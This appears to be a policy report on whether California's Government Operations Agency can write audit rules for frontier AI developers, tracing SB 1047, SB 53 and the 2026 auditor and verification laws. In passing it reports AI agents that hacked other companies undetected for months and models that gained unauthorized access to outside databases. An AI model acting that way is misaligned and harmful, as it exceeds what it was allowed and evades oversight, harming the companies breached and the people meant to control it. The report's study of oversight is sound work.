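# California's Government Operations Agency as a regulator of frontier AI: can it write audit and compliance rules?

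## What the Government Operations Agency does, and what an audit rule has to settle

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is the cabinet-level agency that manages the California state government's computers, personnel, purchasing and data. Since 2024 the state's politicians have repeatedly tried to give it a second role, overseeing the people who check frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which California law defines mainly by the computing power used to train them. Whether GovOps can do that job depends largely on whether it can write competent audit rules, meaning binding regulations that specify who may audit a frontier developer, what they check, against which standard, with what access, and what they report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, under which GovOps designates independent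 verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies qualified to assess the risks of AI systems. His administration's recommendations of November 18, 2026 go further. The state itself would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). On December 1 Newsom announced an executive order for the following week, meant to let agencies start preparing for AI laws that the Legislature has not yet passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put "independent verification" into law, according to Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

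### The agency and its departments

GovOps began in July 2013, when a reorganization that Governor Jerry Brown had proposed in 2012 took effect. The reorganization broke up the State and Consumer Services Agency, moving its internal services to GovOps and its consumer side, including the boards that license accountants, engineers and doctors, to a separate agency. The state's long experience in licensing professionals is probably the closest it has to experience in approving AI auditors, and most of it is outside GovOps.

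Public.Law's *Government Code section 12803.2* lists the agency's eleven member bodies. Four of them handle most of what people usually call "operations". The Department of Technology runs data centers and oversees the state's computer projects and their security. The Department of General Services buys goods and looks after buildings and vehicles, and the Department of Human Resources handles pay and job classifications. The small Office of Data and Innovation helps other departments with digital services. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) reports that the office had 32 partner departments, roughly 60 projects, and a backlog so long that it had stopped looking for new ones.

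The rest of the list is less like housekeeping. It includes two tax authorities, two public pension systems, the State Personnel Board, the Victim Compensation Board and the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), which reviews other agencies' regulations. Several of these bodies write binding regulations of their own:

- The Franchise Tax Board writes them for everyone who pays state income tax, companies included, and the Department of Tax and Fee Administration for retailers and others who owe sales taxes and fees. Both employ auditors who go through private companies' books.
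- The pension systems write them for public employers and their workers, the personnel bodies for the civil service, and the Victim Compensation Board for people who claim compensation.
- OAL writes them for other state agencies. The Office of Administrative Law's *Electronic Submission of Notices of Proposed Action* (2020), for example, tells agencies how to file their rulemaking papers.

The Department of Technology mainly issues policies that bind state agencies and reach private companies only through their contracts with the state.

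The Division of the State Architect, a unit of General Services, already does similar work. It certifies project inspectors, who check on site that builders of public schools and community colleges follow the approved plans, and it sends its own structural engineers to the sites to supervise. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the division had 6,914 active projects in 2024-25, up from 4,493 three years earlier, and 28 authorized engineers, or about 250 projects each. GovOps therefore already contains an office that approves outside inspectors and employs technical staff to check on them. But the school inspectors work from approved drawings and a detailed building code, and nobody has written the equivalent for frontier models.

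The AI duties, however, fall to the agency itself, which in practice means the Secretary's small office. The California Department of Finance's *Legislative Judicial and Executive*, a schedule of state posts and salaries, shows 57 authorized positions for 2026-27 and $7.8 million in salaries. Of these, 28 belong to Cradle-to-Career, a project that links education records. That leaves 29 positions and $4.1 million for everything else. Their titles are those of a coordinating office: deputy secretaries for legislation, communications and workforce development, a general counsel, two staff attorneys, managers and analysts. None of the 29 titles mentions engineering, data or information technology, although seven are generic executive grades that don't indicate the holder's expertise. Cradle-to-Career has nine posts in information technology or research data, all assigned to education records.

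The departments employ far more people than the Secretary's office, and the Secretary can call on them. The state's staffing request for SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, indicates the scale so far. The request, which was before the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review in April 2026, was for one permanent manager at the Department of Technology and a one-time $360,000 for temporary help or consultants. With these resources, the department was to review the law's definitions of frontier model and developer every year, assess the technical and social risks of frontier models, follow federal and international standards, consult researchers and industry, and report to the Legislature. The new requests for the Secretary's own office at the same hearing all concerned education, including ten positions for an office on discrimination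 in schools.

### AI work so far

GovOps has worked on AI since September 2023, when Newsom ordered the state to study generative AI and decide how to use it. State of California's *Reports* lists five publications between November 2023 and July 2025, on generative AI's benefits and risks, preparing state workers, and the effects on vulnerable communities. *Government Code section 11549.65*, as published by Public.Law, now requires state departments to weigh opportunities to buy generative AI in line with the purchasing policies of GovOps and the Departments of General Services and Technology. A 2023 law, AB 302, made the Department of Technology responsible for an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use.

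Newsom added to the list several times in 2026. In March, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* gave General Services and Technology 120 days to propose certifications in which companies that want state contracts "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. GovOps had the same 120 days to propose reforms to the rules on barring contractors. It also had to help give state employees access to vetted AI tools. In May, the Governor of California (2026) told agencies to build a framework for responding to workforce disruption. In August, every state agency had to designate an AI cybersecurity officer, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). GovOps must also give the Legislature a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, by January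 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

Nearly all of this treats the state as a buyer, user or host of AI. That experience is useful, because people who draft purchasing terms learn what vendors will and won't disclose. But a buyer can penalize a vendor only by taking its business elsewhere, and an attestation is the company's own claim, which an audit is meant to test.

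GovOps's role changed on September 18, 2026, when Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the agency until May 1, 2027 to develop and post the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. GovOps has further duties under another section of the Government Code, due on December 1, 2027. With these duties, GovOps begins to decide who may judge private AI companies, so the legal form of its decisions becomes important.

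### How a California agency makes a binding rule

A regulation binds people outside the agency that issues it, so the California Legislature must first pass a statute granting the agency the power to regulate. The agency then goes through rulemaking, the legal procedure for turning the statute's general command into detailed requirements. The Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* describes this sequence.

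The agency begins with research, and may consult the public at this stage. If the proposal is complex or large, the law requires the agency to involve the parties the rule would affect, but neither OAL nor a court can review whether it did. The agency then prepares four documents: the text, a notice, a statement of reasons that identifies the facts and studies behind the proposal, and a form estimating costs to government and the private sector. The statement of reasons also contains an economic impact assessment. For a "major" regulation, one whose estimated impact on California businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million, the agency must write a fuller and more standardized analysis.

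Once the notice is published, the public has at least 45 days to comment in writing, and anyone can force a hearing by requesting one at least 15 days before the comment period closes. The agency has one year from the notice to complete the file and send it to OAL. If it changes the text in a way that readers of the notice could have foreseen, or decides to rely on a new study, it must allow another 15 days for comment. If nobody could have foreseen the change, it must issue a new 45-day notice.

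The agency must also summarize and answer every timely comment on the proposal, by changing the text or giving its reasons for refusing. For a small agency, this duty will be a greater burden than any deadline. Frontier developers can send long technical objections to a rule on testing models for biological risks, for example, and GovOps would have to show in writing that it understood each one. It could hire consultants to draft the replies, but someone on its own staff would still have to know whether they were right.

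The Office of Administrative Law (OAL) then has 30 working days to approve or disapprove the rule. It checks that the agency followed the procedure and applies six tests, which OAL's *Rulemaking Resources and Information* lists as authority, reference, consistency, clarity, nonduplication and necessity. Authority means that some law permits the agency to adopt the rule, and reference means that the agency has identified the statute it is carrying out. Consistency means that the rule does not conflict with other law. Nonduplication means that it does not merely repeat other law. Clarity requires wording that the people directly affected can easily understand. Necessity requires substantial evidence in the file that the rule is needed, which can include expert opinion.

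Micheli (2022), in *OAL's Disapproval Process for Regulations*, stresses that OAL may reject a rule only for failing one of these six standards. OAL's lawyers could therefore return an AI audit rule because a term was vague or because the file gave no reason for a requirement, but not because the tests it prescribed were bad at finding dangerous capabilities. The rule's technical quality is left to the people who write it and those who comment on it. OAL is also part of GovOps, the agency whose rules it would be reviewing, and an agency whose rule is rejected can appeal to the governor.

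An approved regulation normally takes effect on the first day of a quarter. For example, one filed with the Secretary of State between March 1 and May 31 takes effect on July 1, unless a statute sets another date or the agency shows good cause for an earlier one.

These limits could make the governor's date of May 1, 2027, hard to meet. If GovOps had to adopt its criteria for IVOs by ordinary rulemaking, it would need to submit the file to OAL in mid-March to have approval by the end of April. To allow 45 days for comment and a single 15-day round for changes, it would have to publish the notice by mid-January, and even that schedule leaves no days for reading the comments.

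California forbids "underground regulations", which are rules of general application that an agency enforces without having adopted them as regulations. The ban covers criteria, manuals, bulletins and instructions, whatever the agency calls them. Criteria that decide which organizations may verify AI systems look like regulations, so GovOps can post them on its website without rulemaking only if the Legislature has exempted them.

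The ban also fixes the meanings of "rule", "standard" and "guidance", which debates about AI policy tend to blur. A rule is binding because the agency adopted it through the required procedure. A standard is a technical document, often written by a private or international body, that binds nobody until a rule or contract requires people to follow it. Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law or what it recommends, and it becomes an underground regulation if the agency starts punishing people for ignoring it. In 2026 legislators considered a bill, SB 1248, that would let GovOps publish guidance on state agencies' own use of automated decision systems, according to the California Legislature's *State agencies*. Guidance may well be enough for that purpose, but a frontier developer that doesn't want to admit an auditor has no reason to obey it.

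The agency can adopt rules faster in an emergency. It gives five working days' notice to people who have asked for such notices, the public has five calendar days to comment, and the Office of Administrative Law (OAL) decides within ten. The agency does not have to respond to the comments. According to OAL's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?*, the rule usually takes effect on filing and lasts 180 days, and OAL can allow two extensions of 90 days each. The rule lapses unless the agency completes the ordinary procedure within that time, which is at most 360 days.

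To make a finding of emergency, the agency must show with specific facts that only immediate action will avoid serious harm. OAL does not accept convenience, general public need or speculation as grounds. If the agency knew of the problem early enough for ordinary rulemaking, it must also explain why it did not use that process. GovOps could point to the incidents that Newsom recited in the September order, including AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. But the agency has known of those incidents since at least September, so its delay would become harder to explain with each month that passes. The Legislature can spare the agency from making this showing by declaring in the statute that the situation meets the emergency standard, and anyone drafting the bills that Newsom wants agencies to prepare for would do well to consider such a declaration.

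### One audit clause, taken apart

Suppose the Legislature passes a law saying that "an independent auditor shall verify that the developer follows its safety framework." A safety framework is the document in which a developer says how it will identify and control the most serious risks of its models. California raised a similar idea in its September order, when it asked GovOps whether the law should require independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file.

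The order also refers to "periodic audits and evaluations", which are different activities. In an audit, an auditor compares what an organization did with a criterion fixed in advance and concludes whether they match. In an evaluation, testers run a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. In an inspection, inspectors examine premises, equipment or records directly, usually under a legal power to enter. "Verify" could mean any of the three, so the rule writer has to choose which it means and then settle the issues below.

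| Decision | What the rule has to say | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Whether firms or individuals qualify, and by what training, examination or track record | Both: licensing is routine, but someone must know which skills the work takes |
| Independence | Who chooses and pays the auditor; which investments, other business or past jobs disqualify | Ordinary audit law |
| Object and timing | Which models and versions; before release, before internal use, or yearly | Machine learning |
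| Meaning of "follows" | Whether the auditor checks that a promised step took place, or that it was done well | Machine learning, if the second |
| Access | Which papers, staff, logs and forms of the model itself the auditor may use | Machine learning |
| Evidence | How much checking supports a conclusion, and how sure the auditor must be | Audit practice for records; machine learning for model tests |
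| Materiality | Which departures from the framework count as failures | Machine learning, plus biology or cybersecurity |
| Reporting | Who receives the report, when, in what form, and what the public sees | Ordinary administrative law |
| Secrecy | How to protect trade secrets, hazardous details and model files | Mostly ordinary law; protecting the files is technical |
| Penalties | Fines, loss of an auditor's status, hearings and appeals | Ordinary administrative law |
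| Revision | Which edition of any outside standard applies, and when to replace it | Both |

Lawyers and accountants who have never trained a model could draft the entries on independence, reporting and penalties by adapting rules that already govern financial auditors. They would face political disputes and a shortage of qualified people without ties to the developers, but few technical problems. GovOps could not settle every point alone. For example, under the authority test it cannot create a fine that no statute allows.

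The word "follows" can be read narrowly or broadly. A developer might promise in its framework to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the help is substantial. On a narrow reading, the auditor asks for the test report and compares its date with the release date. Any competent auditor can do that, and two auditors will reach the same answer. On a broad reading, the auditor has to judge the test itself and decide whether it could have detected the ability at all. That depends on whether the testers knew enough biology, gave the model tools and enough attempts, and tried a version that had not been trained to refuse.

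GovOps could reasonably start with the narrow reading. It would catch companies that break their own promises, which outsiders often cannot detect at present, and it suits an agency with GovOps's staff. But because each company writes its own promises, a developer with a weak framework would pass more easily than one with a demanding framework, and a developer that expected to fail could weaken its framework before the audit. The broad reading avoids this problem, but GovOps would have to write and defend a definition of adequate testing.

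Deciding how much access auditors get is similarly difficult. An auditor who uses a model through the same interface as a paying customer sees it with its safeguards on, and learns little about what it could do for someone who got around them. Better tests require a version without safeguards, permission to train the model further, or the company's internal logs. Each creates a security risk that the developer will raise in its comments on the rule, sometimes with good reason. Requiring "sufficient access" would not solve the problem, because it would let the developer decide what is sufficient and give OAL grounds to return the rule for lack of clarity.

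Financial auditing is a partial guide to what evidence a rule should require. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute degree of confidence that the accounts are right, from limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that nothing suspicious came to light. A rule could use both levels for checking records, such as a sample of those showing who approved a release. Financial practice helps less with model tests, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, while a failure shows only that these testers, with the time and methods they had, did not get it to succeed. No fixed number of test questions can prove that the model is incapable of the task, so the rule would have to say how hard the testers must try.

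Materiality is harder to settle. In financial accounts, a mistake is material if it could change a reasonable reader's decisions, and auditors often start from a rough figure such as 5 percent of profit. AI safety has no common unit like money. If a developer runs 39 of the 40 tests it promised, the missing one may be a formality or the only one that dealt with biological weapons. The rule could instead name categories, for example by treating any skipped test for catastrophic risks as material, but its writers would need to know which tests those are.

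Whatever GovOps settled would then become outdated. An agency can incorporate an outside standard by reference, but OAL's regulations require the agency to identify the document by title and date. To adopt a newer edition, the agency has to amend the rule, with notice and comment again. This works well enough for building codes, but methods for testing frontier models can change several times in the year that a single rulemaking may take.

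Newsom's September order raised one way for GovOps to avoid settling much of this itself. It asked the agency to study a system in which developers' filings would be verified against standards that an IVO had judged adequate. GovOps would pick the IVO and let it choose the tests. Delegating part of the legally required checking to a private organization would shorten the rule considerably. GovOps would still need enough machine-learning knowledge to tell a capable applicant from one that only sounds capable, and to notice later if an IVO had approved a weak standard to please the developers who pay it. The State Architect handles the same problem in school construction by employing its own structural engineers. The administration's November recommendations leaned instead toward having the state set the baseline itself.

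## The 2024 plan for a Board of Frontier Models, and the 2025 law that dropped it

Newsom's September 2026 order was the second plan to put GovOps in charge of the people who check frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill would have gone further than the order by requiring GovOps to write binding rules for auditors by a fixed date and a board of experts to approve them. Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, the law he signed a year later, gave GovOps no part in overseeing developers.

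### What developers and auditors would have had to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so no existing model met it.

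Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

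From January 1, 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would sign a report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, including any failures. The public would get a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could demand the full report. Two other requirements would have made the auditor's work easier. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance, and the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

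But the auditor was to check compliance with all of the bill's safety duties, many of which depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". That is the broad kind of audit, which also covers the quality of the testing. The bill gave auditors access to "unredacted materials", which clearly includes documents but may not include the model itself. It set no qualifications for auditors and let developers choose their own.

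GovOps was supposed to fill these gaps. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it had to issue regulations to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of the audit process. The regulations had to be at least consistent with guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. GovOps could have drawn on the expertise in that guidance, but it would have had to work out its own answers where the two bodies had published nothing.

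Under the 2024 plan, audits would have begun up to a year before the rules were due. In the meantime, auditors were to follow "best practices for auditors", though hardly any existed in the field. The board's membership would also have begun on January 1, 2026, leaving GovOps a year to draft the rules, take them through ordinary rulemaking and win the board's approval. Because a single rulemaking can take about a year, GovOps would have had to start on the next edition almost as soon as it finished the first. The clause requiring auditors to follow GovOps's regulations also cited the subsection on computing thresholds instead of the one on auditing, though a court would probably have disregarded the mistake.

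GovOps would also have had to update those thresholds every year, and the Assembly committee's analysis shows how much technical judgment that would have taken. The fine-tuning threshold was nearly a third of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model. Yet according to OpenAI's own guidance, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The original developer would therefore have stayed responsible for a model that someone else had altered a great deal, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. The committee left the regulator to find a better number as evidence came in. If GovOps missed the annual deadline,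 the old thresholds would have stayed in force, but the bill had no such fallback for late audit rules.

### The board's nine seats

The Board of Frontier Models would have sat inside GovOps but outside the control of the Department of Technology. Three authorities shared the appointments:

- The governor appointed five members, each subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community (people who publish models for anyone to download and modify), one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
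- The Speaker of the Assembly appointed two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee appointed two members, for whom the bill set no qualifications.

The board's makeup suited the hardest parts of an audit rule. A weapons expert could judge whether a test for biological risks was sound, and the academics could judge how much access to a model a tester needs. The plan gave no seat to an auditor or anyone experienced in licensing professionals, but GovOps's lawyers could have supplied that knowledge more easily than they could have learned machine learning.

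The plan would have protected the board from developers much better than from the governor. It barred members from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have been a current executive of a frontier developer with shares in the firm. But members, who could serve at most eight years in a row, could be removed at will by whoever had appointed them. A governor who disliked a draft rule could have dismissed five of the nine members, along with the executive officer who ran the board.

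The board would also have been mostly limited to approving or rejecting the regulations and guidance that GovOps drafted. If it rejected an audit rule, auditors would have had to work without one until GovOps produced a better draft. The executive officer was the only employee the bill mentioned.

### How the bill lost its staff

Early versions of SB 1047 called for more staff. They would have created a Frontier Model Division, a regulatory office to receive developers' reports and set standards. Readers can follow what happened to the division in the committee analyses and in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the official summaries of successive versions.

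| Version (2024) | Who would do the work | Who would supervise | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The department | Where appropriate, with an accreditation scheme for auditors |
| June 20 | Frontier Model Division, in GovOps | Five-member board | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release |
| July 3 | Frontier Model Division, in GovOps | Board | From 2028, yearly |
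| August 19 | GovOps, with no separate division | Board approves the rules | From 2026, yearly |
| Final | GovOps, with no separate division | Nine-member board approves the rules | From 2026, yearly |

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the division's duties in the March version would have included reviewing developers' yearly certifications, advising the Attorney General on violations, issuing safety standards, accrediting auditors, publishing anonymized incident reports and drafting model jury instructions. The committee doubted that a state office could handle the technical work alone, and wrote that independent audits "may be critical" given the sophistication required, as might more resources for the division. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, had proposed either letting the division audit developers itself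 or requiring audits by firms the division had certified.

The Assembly's privacy committee chose certified auditors in June. Its amendments made audits mandatory and moved the division from the Department of Technology to GovOps, under a five-member board. The committee said the division now needed supervision because it would decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The board was meant to bring transparency and public participation, and to keep the division "fair and free of bias". Its three reserved seats went to academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, so it represented interested parties more than safety experts. The expertise was to come from the division's staff. Developers would pay for the staff through fees, but the Legislature would still have to release the money each year.

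The August 19 amendments removed the division, its fees and its fund. Developers would instead send their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, and GovOps would take over the rulemaking. Wiener's office described the change as streamlining, since the Attorney General had always been the enforcer. By the time the bill passed, the board had grown to nine members and added experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity.

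The changes made the final board much better qualified than the June version to recognize a bad audit rule, but they removed expertise below it. Only whatever staff GovOps could find would have the job of writing good rules, and nobody would accredit the auditors. The same amendments brought the first audits forward by two years. Wiener may have had good political reasons for the changes, because a new regulatory office is easy to attack, but they made writing the rules considerably harder.

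### The likely cost, and the objections

In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed measure to create a commission overseeing certain frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties on the industry. That is probably well above what SB 1047 would have needed in its final form, because a commission with its own staff would do more than GovOps's rule-writers. Still, with the division's fees gone, GovOps would have had to ask the Legislature for any money it needed.

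Industry groups mostly objected to state rules, regardless of who wrote them. In a May 2024 letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, a coalition argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The coalition had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would make "far more sense" to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute finish its work first, and that companies could not tell which "industry best practices" or standards bodies the bill meant. Wiener replied that the wording was deliberately open-ended because the field would keep changing, and that California could not count on Congress to act. The committee only partly accepted his case for open-ended wording. It called the language "arguably overly vague" and said that both developers and prosecutors needed concrete benchmarks.

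A dispute over the bill suggests what might have happened when GovOps published a draft rule. An early version asked developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The Senate committee answered that developers only had to determine whether they could give such an assurance, and that most would presumably say no and take precautions instead. The Assembly committee nonetheless found the provision confusing and deleted it. So even a bill whose sponsors included an AI safety group contained a requirement that made poor technical sense, and it took hostile comments from industry to remove it. GovOps would have needed staff who could distinguish objections like this one from merely self-serving ones.

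The committee also responded to criticism that the regulator would be too powerful. It pointed out that the division could change the computing thresholds but not the $100 million cost threshold, which kept small companies outside the bill's scope, and it denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". That denial somewhat understated the effect of the committee's own amendments, which would have barred developers, starting in 2028, from using or releasing a model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The final bill dropped the certificate, so an unfavorable audit would have exposed a developer to enforcement but would not have automatically blocked a release.

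### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate agreed to the final text 30 to 9 the next day, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his message, which the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes in part, he objected to the bill's focus on size. He wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He called adaptability critical for a technology still in its infancy and wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He accepted that the state needed safety rules and should not wait for a catastrophe before adopting them.

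The yearly updates were meant to make the rules adaptable, but only within narrow limits. GovOps could have lowered the computing threshold when smaller models became dangerous, but the cost threshold would still have excluded any model that was cheap to train. Newsom was right about that weakness, but it came from the Legislature's reluctance to trust a regulator with more discretion. If he wanted adaptable rules, he could equally have asked for a stronger regulator.

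### SB 53 and the disappearance of the audits

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had convened a group of experts to advise on regulation. The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It discussed at length what companies should disclose, how they should report incidents, and how legislators should decide which developers to cover.

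Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which still included an audit requirement in the summer of 2025. The requirement was more modest than SB 1047's and closer to the narrow kind of audit. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to assess whether it had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The Attorney General could also have written regulations, but only to update the definition of a large developer. GovOps had no role in the audits, so auditors would have had no obvious source of detailed rules even if the requirement had survived.

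The bill lost both the audits and the power to write regulations before it became law in September 2025. The working group's report is unlikely to be the reason, since an audit is an obvious way to verify. Politics and money are likelier reasons. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed a bill with similar features a year earlier, and the same business groups opposed this one. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, had told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that carrying out the summer version would take eight new staff and about $2 million a year, a cost it could not absorb. The audits were also easy to give up because they would not begin for more than four years. Because the law omits the power to write regulations, any change to the definitions now has to go through the Legislature.

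Besides requiring safety frameworks, the final law protects employees who report dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state bill on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. It divides the state's work among four bodies:

- The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, but must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.
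- The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and advises the Legislature on changing them.
- The Attorney General can sue developers that break the law.
- GovOps hosts the consortium that is planning the CalCompute cluster.

This arrangement makes some sense task by task, because Cal OES already handles emergencies and the Attorney General already sues companies. But no single office has all the information or is responsible for routinely checking whether a developer's framework matches its actual practice. SB 1047 was deliberately written to keep the Department of Technology separate from the board, yet the department got the most technical of the four tasks, with very little new staff to do it.

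CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, was the part of SB 1047 that even some opponents liked. The Senate Judiciary Committee had cited a newspaper report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialized AI chips while Stanford's natural language group had 68. Early drafts called for the Department of Technology to build the cluster with the help of consultants, but by August 2024 the bill called only for a consortium of 14 people to write a plan. SB 53 kept the consortium and moved its deadline to January 1, 2027, after which it dissolves. The cluster is to go to the University of California if possible. According to Lawfare, it is meant to give startups, academics and nonprofits access to computing that a few wealthy companies now control. It could also help independent testers, at least with models that developers publish for download.

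GovOps told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that the consortium would cost $2.5 million for expert contractors, planning and staff, but could not break the figure down. It expected to use contract workers because of the short deadline. That is a reasonable way to produce a single report, but it would work less well for audit rules, which the agency would have to defend and revise for years after the contractors left.

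### The first year of SB 53

Critics quickly noticed that SB 53 lacked audits. The law requires companies to keep their own commitments, but ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) noted that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to start with a news report, a whistleblower or the Attorney General's own suspicions. In defense of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement it, says that it trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to check their claims. The two accounts are compatible because the state can investigate when it has a reason to, but no one checks compliance by default. One bill, AB 1, attempts to change that by placing outside experts inside large developers.

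The study came out on November 10, 2026, about a year after the law passed. It notes that dangers that were hypothetical have since been documented: models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities, and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The study defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to stricter rules that might quickly become outdated. It also says California should eventually go beyond SB 53. The state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

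The part of the study most relevant to state capacity is its list of decisions still to be settled well. They include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should rank incident reports by importance. None of these is as hard as writing an audit rule, but each needs someone in government who understands the models. The study is sympathetic to the law, and its co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group that proposed the law's approach, so its view that the state needs more ability to check companies' claims carries some weight.

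Michael Chen, one of the study's 13 writers, has since gone to Cal OES. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, is at OpenAI. If GovOps wants its own experts to judge verification organizations, it will be recruiting from the same small group and competing with the same employers.

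## The 2026 laws on AI auditors and verification organizations

GovOps will need those experts because of SB 813, one of two laws on checking AI that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The other, AB 1405, covers AI auditors, the outside people and organizations that check an AI system against a legal requirement or a published standard. Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan designed the bills to work together. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law to join a public registry. SB 813 also lets an auditor apply to become an IVO, a title for organizations that have shown they can assess the risks of the models themselves. GovOps runs the registry and awards the title. Neither law requires any company to hire an auditor.

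### What the laws require

The final texts, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce, divide the work as follows.

| Duty or power | Who holds it | Date | Formal rulemaking? | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application requirements and criteria for IVOs (SB 813) | GovOps | January 1, 2028 | Not mentioned, but probably | How much expertise is "sufficient", and which methods are good enough |
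| Procedures for suspending or removing an IVO (SB 813) | GovOps | January 1, 2028 | Not mentioned, but probably | How serious a failure has to be |
| Working groups, with a report to the Legislature (SB 813) | GovOps | No separate date | No | Who joins, apart from safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies |
| Yearly report on methods, funding and governance (SB 813) | Each IVO | At least 12 months after designation | No | What to redact |
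| Registry, fees and complaint system (AB 1405) | GovOps | January 1, 2029 | Probably, for the fees | How much of the cost to recover |
| Ban on unregistered compliance audits (AB 1405) | GovOps, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | January 1, 2029 | No, the statute imposes it | Which activities count as an audit |
| Extra professional standards for auditors (AB 1405) | GovOps | None | Yes | Whether to adopt any |
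| Investigating complaints (AB 1405) | GovOps, with the Board of Accountancy for accountants | No separate date | No | Whether to investigate |

Newsom's September order tells GovOps to carry out both laws sooner, although an order cannot bring forward the statutory ban on unregistered auditors.

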